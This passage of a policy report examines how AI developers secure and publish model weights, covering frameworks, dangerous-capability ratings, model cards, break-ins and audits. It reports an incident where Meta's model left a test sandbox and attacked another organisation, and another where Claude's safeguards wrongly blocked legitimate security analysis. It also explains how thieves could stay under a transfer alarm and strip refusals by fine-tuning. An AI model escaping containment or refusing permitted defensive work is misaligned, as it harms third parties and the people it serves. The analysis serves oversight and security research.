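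A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could leave a safety margin by publishing only if the model stays moderate after, for instance, ten times the fine-tuning it expects outsiders to attempt this year. It could also offer the model as a closed product for several months first and watch how people misuse it. Meta had Muse Spark 1.2 on the market for at least nine weeks before the open release. Such a period can reveal common tricks for getting around refusals, but not what people could do by retraining the weights, which they don't yet have.

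### How open models lower the rating of closed ones

When Microsoft assesses how dangerous a model is, it also considers the model's marginal uplift, which is how much the model adds to the tools and information already available, "including currently available open-weights models". An open-weights model from another company can therefore lower the rating of a model that Microsoft keeps closed, and so reduce the security Microsoft has to provide for it.

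Suppose that 10 in 100 people complete the weapons exercise with ordinary internet search and 35 in 100 complete it with the example model. If the model were Microsoft's, the company would probably rate it high. If another developer then published a model with which 33 in 100 succeeded, Microsoft's model would help only 2 more people in 100 succeed. Microsoft could then lower the model's rating to medium, and its framework would require only baseline security.

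This is mostly reasonable for protection against theft, as long as the open model matches the closed one at the dangerous task and not only on general tests. The people who might steal the closed model also have to be able to run the open one. Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Mint, so a small group could plausibly run it, though a lone amateur might struggle. Microsoft would also need to check whether fine-tuning would improve its model more than the open one, since a thief could fine-tune the stolen model.

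The rule is much riskier when used to decide whether to publish weights. If five developers in turn each published a model that raised the success rate by 5 percentage points, each could say that its model added little to what was already available. Together they would have raised the rate from 10% to 35%, an increase that would earn a single model a high rating. The baseline for comparison can never fall again, because the earlier models remain in circulation.

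Meta's experiments have the same problem, since the people in the comparison group may use existing AI models. A year after Meta published a model, that model would count as an existing one, so it would necessarily add nothing to what the comparison group could already do. To find out whether publication was a mistake, Meta would have to compare the model with what people could do the day before its release. This fixed comparison is also better for deciding whether to publish, while the up-to-date one is better for estimating how much a thief would gain.

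### What the other developers publish

xAI publishes the weights of models it has replaced. It released Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Waiting until a model is out of date protects xAI's sales, and probably reduces the added danger if other open models have overtaken it by then. But a model's age says nothing about its abilities. If nobody had published anything comparable, a year-old model that could help make a weapon would be just as dangerous as on its first day.

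Nvidia and Cohere regularly publish model weights as part of their business, including those of Nemotron 3 Ultra and Command A+. Their promises to restrict access to weights matter mainly before a model's weights are released, and for the models they don't publish.

Microsoft, G42 and Naver have mostly published smaller models: Microsoft's Phi series, G42's Arabic and English model Jais, and Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED models. Of the three, only G42 mentions open release in its security levels, and it allows it at the lowest level. Microsoft and Amazon also distribute Muse Spark Open through their cloud services. They will have to protect the files from alteration, but not from theft.

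### The arguments for and against publishing

Meta first argues that publishing weights lets people outside the company inspect a model and test its abilities, which should improve the methods for finding risks. Outsiders don't need Meta's permission, and they can publish results that Meta would prefer to keep quiet. For example, Wei and colleagues could fine-tune Evo 2 and probe its internal activity for their study because anyone can download the model.

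Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is more concerned with power. Nolan reports that in an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. If the best free models are Chinese, developers everywhere will build on those, whatever American companies do with their own weights. The Indian Express noted that three Chinese models scored higher than Muse Spark Open on a test of coding tasks. Companies that run a model themselves can keep their data private and avoid depending on a supplier.

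In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, accepted that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. After the break-in, Hugging Face needed a capable model to analyse the attack, but the safeguards on Anthropic's closed Claude models wrongly flagged the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, CBS News reported. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

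Critics worry most about the loss of oversight. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. It could do this partly because it oversees the systems Claude runs on. If those people had downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, its developer would probably never have known. Critics also note that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't correct a bad decision.

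Both sides have evidence, but it concerns different kinds of danger. The argument about defenders is strongest for cyberattacks, because a model that finds a flaw in software can help fix it, and the fix can reach millions of computers in days. It is weaker for biology. A model that helps someone grow a pathogen may also help researchers look for a vaccine, but testing and distributing the vaccine takes much longer. For the example model, the critics have the better case unless equally capable models are already public.

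Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie. This seems to conflict with Zuckerberg's suggestion, which TechCentral.ie also reported, that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret. But Wang's statement suggests that Meta and its critics agree that some models are too dangerous to publish and mainly disagree about which ones.

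In its framework, Meta also describes an option between the two. It supports giving trusted scientists access to a model's chemical and biological abilities with fewer safeguards, and would consider early or special access for people who defend important software. The weights could stay on Meta's servers, where the company could monitor use and revoke access. This would provide many of the benefits of openness at less risk, but Meta would decide whom to trust. It would also have to decide quickly, since a company in the middle of an attack, as Hugging Face was, can't wait weeks for approval.

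## What outsiders can check

A framework describes how a developer intends to protect its weights. To find out whether the developer does this, outsiders can read what it publishes about each model, look at independent ratings and study past break-ins. Most of this evidence is about what the models can do, with very little on who could copy their weights.

### What the model reports contain

| Model | Rating for dangerous abilities | Should stronger security follow? | What the developer writes about its weights |
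|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | High for chemical and biological weapons, before safeguards | Yes | Five general practices |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | The same, and possibly high for cyberattacks | Yes | The same practices still apply |
| Nova Premier (Amazon) | Below all three thresholds | No | Nothing |
| Nova 2.0 Lite (Amazon) | Below all three thresholds | No | Nothing |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | xAI has no tiers linked to security | No | No chapter on the subject |

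None of the three companies reports that an outsider has tried to steal these models' weights.

Meta comes closest to giving evidence, because its framework promises an overview of weight security with each frontier release. In the Muse Spark report of April 2026, which runs to more than 150 pages, the overview takes up less than one. Meta describes five "pillars":

- a central inventory of where the weights are, with a process for finding copies that nobody registered;
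- a sensitivity score for each checkpoint, with stricter controls for higher scores;
- limits on who can read or change the weights, backed by further layers of defence;
- continuous monitoring for unauthorised access, tampering and theft;
- research on likely attackers, which Meta uses to improve its defences.

The framework's baseline covers only models that Meta releases, but the inventory described in the overview follows weights "from inception", so it should include a model that Meta trained and then shelved. Scoring each checkpoint separately is sensible, because one from the first week of training is much less dangerous than one from the last.

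Meta doesn't say which attackers its security practices should stop, how many people can copy the weights, or whether anyone outside the company has tested the controls. Its framework requires heightened access controls for models with a high risk rating, but Meta bases its sensitivity scores on "a range of factors" without saying whether the rating is one of them. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that Muse Spark received the stronger protection the framework requires.

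The high rating is well supported. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Muse Spark scored 49.7 percent, while expert virologists average 22.1 percent. Meta also tested a version without safety training, which is roughly what a thief would have after removing the model's refusals. Meta did not test what a thief could achieve by fine-tuning the model for harm, because it assumed "a user without access to model weights".

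In July, Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 was more capable, particularly at cyberattacks, and offered it to outside developers through an API. Meta shortened its account of weight security to two sentences, which refer back to the same pillars. The original controls may already have been strong enough for a more dangerous model, but readers can't confirm this from anything Meta has published.

### What Amazon's ratings leave out

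Amazon applies its extra security measures only once a model crosses one of the company's thresholds. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Amazon's most capable model at the time had crossed none. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion about a newer model. Both teams work for Amazon. Under the company's own rules, ordinary security was therefore enough for both models, but whether that was right depends on how well Amazon tested them.

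The consultancy Nemesys Insights asked Nova Premier 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and ways of delivering a pathogen. The model refused or partly deflected 42 and answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that experts thought it should definitely have refused. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold, and it called the analysis limited and exploratory.

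The 42 questions that Nemesys didn't get fully answered are a weak guide to the risk from theft, because a thief who removed the model's refusals probably would get full answers. Amazon's hacking tests had the same weakness. In one exercise, Nova Premier worked out how to attack a program, but a content filter stopped it before it wrote the finished attack. Krishna and colleagues counted this as a limit on the model's potential for harm, but the filter wouldn't run on a stolen copy.

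METR reviewed the tests of automated AI research and noticed that filters had been running during some of them. It recommended repeating certain tests with the safeguards off. Amazon's framework calls for evaluating the most a model can do, so testing without safeguards should have been the normal procedure.

The study of Nova 2.0 Lite was much larger, with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys again placed the model below the threshold, but found that it gave people meaningful help with planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by improving its filters and its monitoring of related topics. Those changes were a reasonable response to misuse by customers, but they don't prevent theft, and Amazon reported no change in how it protected the weights.

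In its technical report on the Nova 2 family, Amazon names seven other firms that probed the models for harmful behaviour or tested their guardrails. Including Nemesys and METR, nine outside organisations examined how Amazon's models behave or what they can do. Amazon doesn't report that any of them examined who could copy the model weights.

### Model cards from xAI and Microsoft

xAI used to publish even less. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any published safety tests, as Fortune (2025) reported, and issued a model card later. Its cards now appear more regularly. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company assessed malicious use, loss of control, and dangerous abilities in weapons, hacking and manipulation. For Grok 4.5, xAI described the card's primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities. A reader can learn from such cards how well a model refuses or writes code.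 They give no way to check the encryption, role-based access and monitoring that xAI says protect its weights.

The most useful facts Microsoft could publish about a model would be its pre-mitigation rating and the result of the latest mock theft. Outsiders could use the rating to see which security tier should apply. The mock theft would show whether that tier worked, provided Microsoft also said how skilled the testers were and how long they had. Microsoft's framework already calls for these exercises at the high tier, so publishing a short result would take little extra work.

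### What a grade measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies from A to F, including Meta and xAI but not Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, G42, Magic, Cohere or Naver. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the Institute averaged their grades. The experts worked from public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, which Meta returned and xAI didn't.

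Meta received a D+ overall and a C− for its safety framework. xAI received an F overall and a D for its framework. Anthropic came first, with a C+ overall and a B− for its framework.

The Institute gives no separate grade for information security, and none of its 37 indicators is named after it. A few are related to it, including one on how companies treat risks in their frameworks, which can include weight security, and one on bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. But the overall grade also reflects watermarking, user privacy, military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. xAI scored 0.65 on a scale where a D− starts at 0.7, so a little more openness about its models could have earned it a passing grade without making the weights any safer.

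The grades also go out of date quickly. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, four weeks before xAI replaced its framework. The D therefore applies to the December 2025 version, in which xAI still claimed that it could stop any motivated thief who wasn't working for a state.

Even a grade for information security would have limited value if the experts based it on documents. Suppose two developers publish the same security policy, and both promise that only thirty people can copy the weights. This is true at one company, but at the other an engineer set up a test account with broad access two years ago and forgot about it. The two would get the same grade, because finding the account would require searching the second company's network. The 2025 assessment of twelve companies' frameworks and METR's count of commitments have the same limit, because both compare texts.

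Such ratings are still useful because they expose missing commitments and make it harder for a company to weaken a promise unnoticed. The Institute also recommended that Meta set up a way to audit its framework, which would produce some of the evidence the experts lacked.

### Break-ins and other failures

In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign logins to its services. They used it to forge logins and read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed before Microsoft did. A US government review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul.

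In November 2023 hackers from Russian intelligence guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that didn't have multifactor authentication. They used the account to get into the email of senior executives and security staff, and Microsoft didn't detect them until January 2024. The hackers then used information from the emails to reach some of the company's source code.

Microsoft hasn't reported that either group reached model weights. Both groups worked for states, whereas the high tier in Microsoft's framework is meant to stop criminals and insiders, and both intrusions began before that framework existed. The intrusions are still relevant because they exploited missing multifactor authentication, which RAND lists at SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs. Microsoft surely required it for most accounts, but the attackers needed only one without it. Microsoft announced a company-wide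 security programme in early November 2023, before the second intrusion, and expanded it in 2024. Outsiders can't easily tell how far that work has reached the systems that hold its weights.

The known failures at xAI involved credentials. In early 2025 an employee put an API key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The firm GitGuardian, which searches public code for leaked secrets, warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April. The key gave access to dozens of private models, some unreleased. In July a US government employee exposed another xAI key, which gave access to about fifty models.

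These keys let people send questions to the models, which is very different from copying the weights. But if the example model had been among them, a stranger could have asked it for help with a weapon before xAI had finished testing it, or collected its answers to distil it. Keeping a model unreleased prevents both only if the developer can keep track of its keys. The two-month delay is a bad sign for xAI's monitoring, though the company may watch its weights more closely than its keys.

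In Meta's most recent failure, which it disclosed on 5 August 2026, its model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into another organisation's systems. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, Meta's testing partner Irregular had misconfigured the test. Two days after the disclosure, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to question Meta's containment, its ability to detect such behaviour as it happens, and how it decides to loosen a model's safeguards for a test.

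The model attacked someone else's systems, so this wasn't a theft of Meta's weights. A model under test usually runs on separate servers and only sends commands into the sandbox, so escaping the sandbox doesn't automatically give it access to its own files. But the incident shows that Meta's security depends partly on other companies, which its overview of weight security doesn't discuss. It is also a reason to be cautious about outside testing, since every tester with access can make a mistake.

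This record is too thin to rank the companies. Large companies attract more attackers, and some intrusions become known only because a customer or a journalist notices them. A developer with no known incidents may have excellent security or poor monitoring.

### Does secrecy protect the weights?

Developers say publishing details would help attackers. Meta, for example, didn't describe all of Muse Spark's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, "to avoid disclosure that would weaken its protections". The same reasoning applies to weight security, and the Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold details for this reason.

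Publishing some security details would clearly help thieves. If they knew that an alarm went off when someone moved more than 50 gigabytes an hour, they could move 40 an hour and take a two-terabyte model in a little over two days without triggering it. If they knew who could copy the weights, they would know whom to bribe, and a list of unrepaired flaws would help them even more.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for facts that don't show a thief what to do. A criminal group learns almost nothing useful from a statement that 25 people can copy the weights, or that an outside team tested the defences in March. Security engineers have long argued that a good system should stay safe even if the enemy knows its design, as long as the keys remain secret. This holds well for encryption but less well for alarms, which work partly because intruders don't know what sets them off.

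Publishing a target level, such as SL3, would give outsiders a standard to hold the company to. The best objection is that it could direct thieves to the weakest developer, such as one that announced SL2 while its rivals announced SL3. But capable attackers can find weak security by probing, which customers and legislators can't do. A company worried about the risk could tell its government first and publish the level after reaching it. The target alone would prove nothing about the company's actual security, as xAI's unsupported claim of 2025 showed.

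A confidential audit would provide better evidence. The auditor would see the details and publish only a conclusion. Amazon and METR already use this arrangement when assessing models for dangerous abilities. For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon gave METR test transcripts and private information, including an upper limit on how long Amazon had used the model internally before release. METR published its conclusion and explained that it rested mainly on results Amazon had supplied. An auditor of weight security could likewise publish a conclusion without revealing where the weights are.

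To check a company's account of a security audit, outsiders would need to see the auditor's own words. In its summary of the evaluation, Amazon states that external reviewers agree the model is safe for public release. METR, whose statement Krishna and colleagues print in full, concludes only that the model doesn't cross the threshold for automated AI research. A company could similarly turn an auditor's "we found no serious flaws in the access list" into "independent experts confirm that our weights are secure".

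The company would also choose and pay the auditor and, as with SOC 2, decide what the audit covers. Readers would need to know what the auditor examined and whether it tried to break in or only read documents. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but a developer could commission one now.

Summaries of break-in tests would show most directly whether a thief could succeed. For example, a company might report that a team of six spent three months trying to steal the weights, starting with an ordinary employee's account. The team reached a server that held the weights, but an automatic block stopped the transfer. The company might add that it fixed the flaw within three weeks and that the team failed when it tried again. This summary wouldn't help a thief if the company fixed the flaw before publishing it. The testers wouldn't need to touch the real weights, because the company could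 store a dummy file of the same size behind the same controls.

The strength of such a test depends partly on the attacking team's size and budget. RAND's SL3 assumes ten professionals with up to $1 million, so six people with a smaller budget would be a weaker test. Even if one in three capable teams could steal the weights, a developer would pass a single test two times out of three, and three independent tests in a row about 30 percent of the time. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence of security, and companies should repeat the tests with different teams. A single successful attack proves that the weights were vulnerable, which may be why companies hesitate to promise in advance that they will publish the results.

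Meta could publish such results in its existing security overview, including which attackers it aims to stop, how many people can copy the weights, and what happened the last time an outside team tried to steal them.
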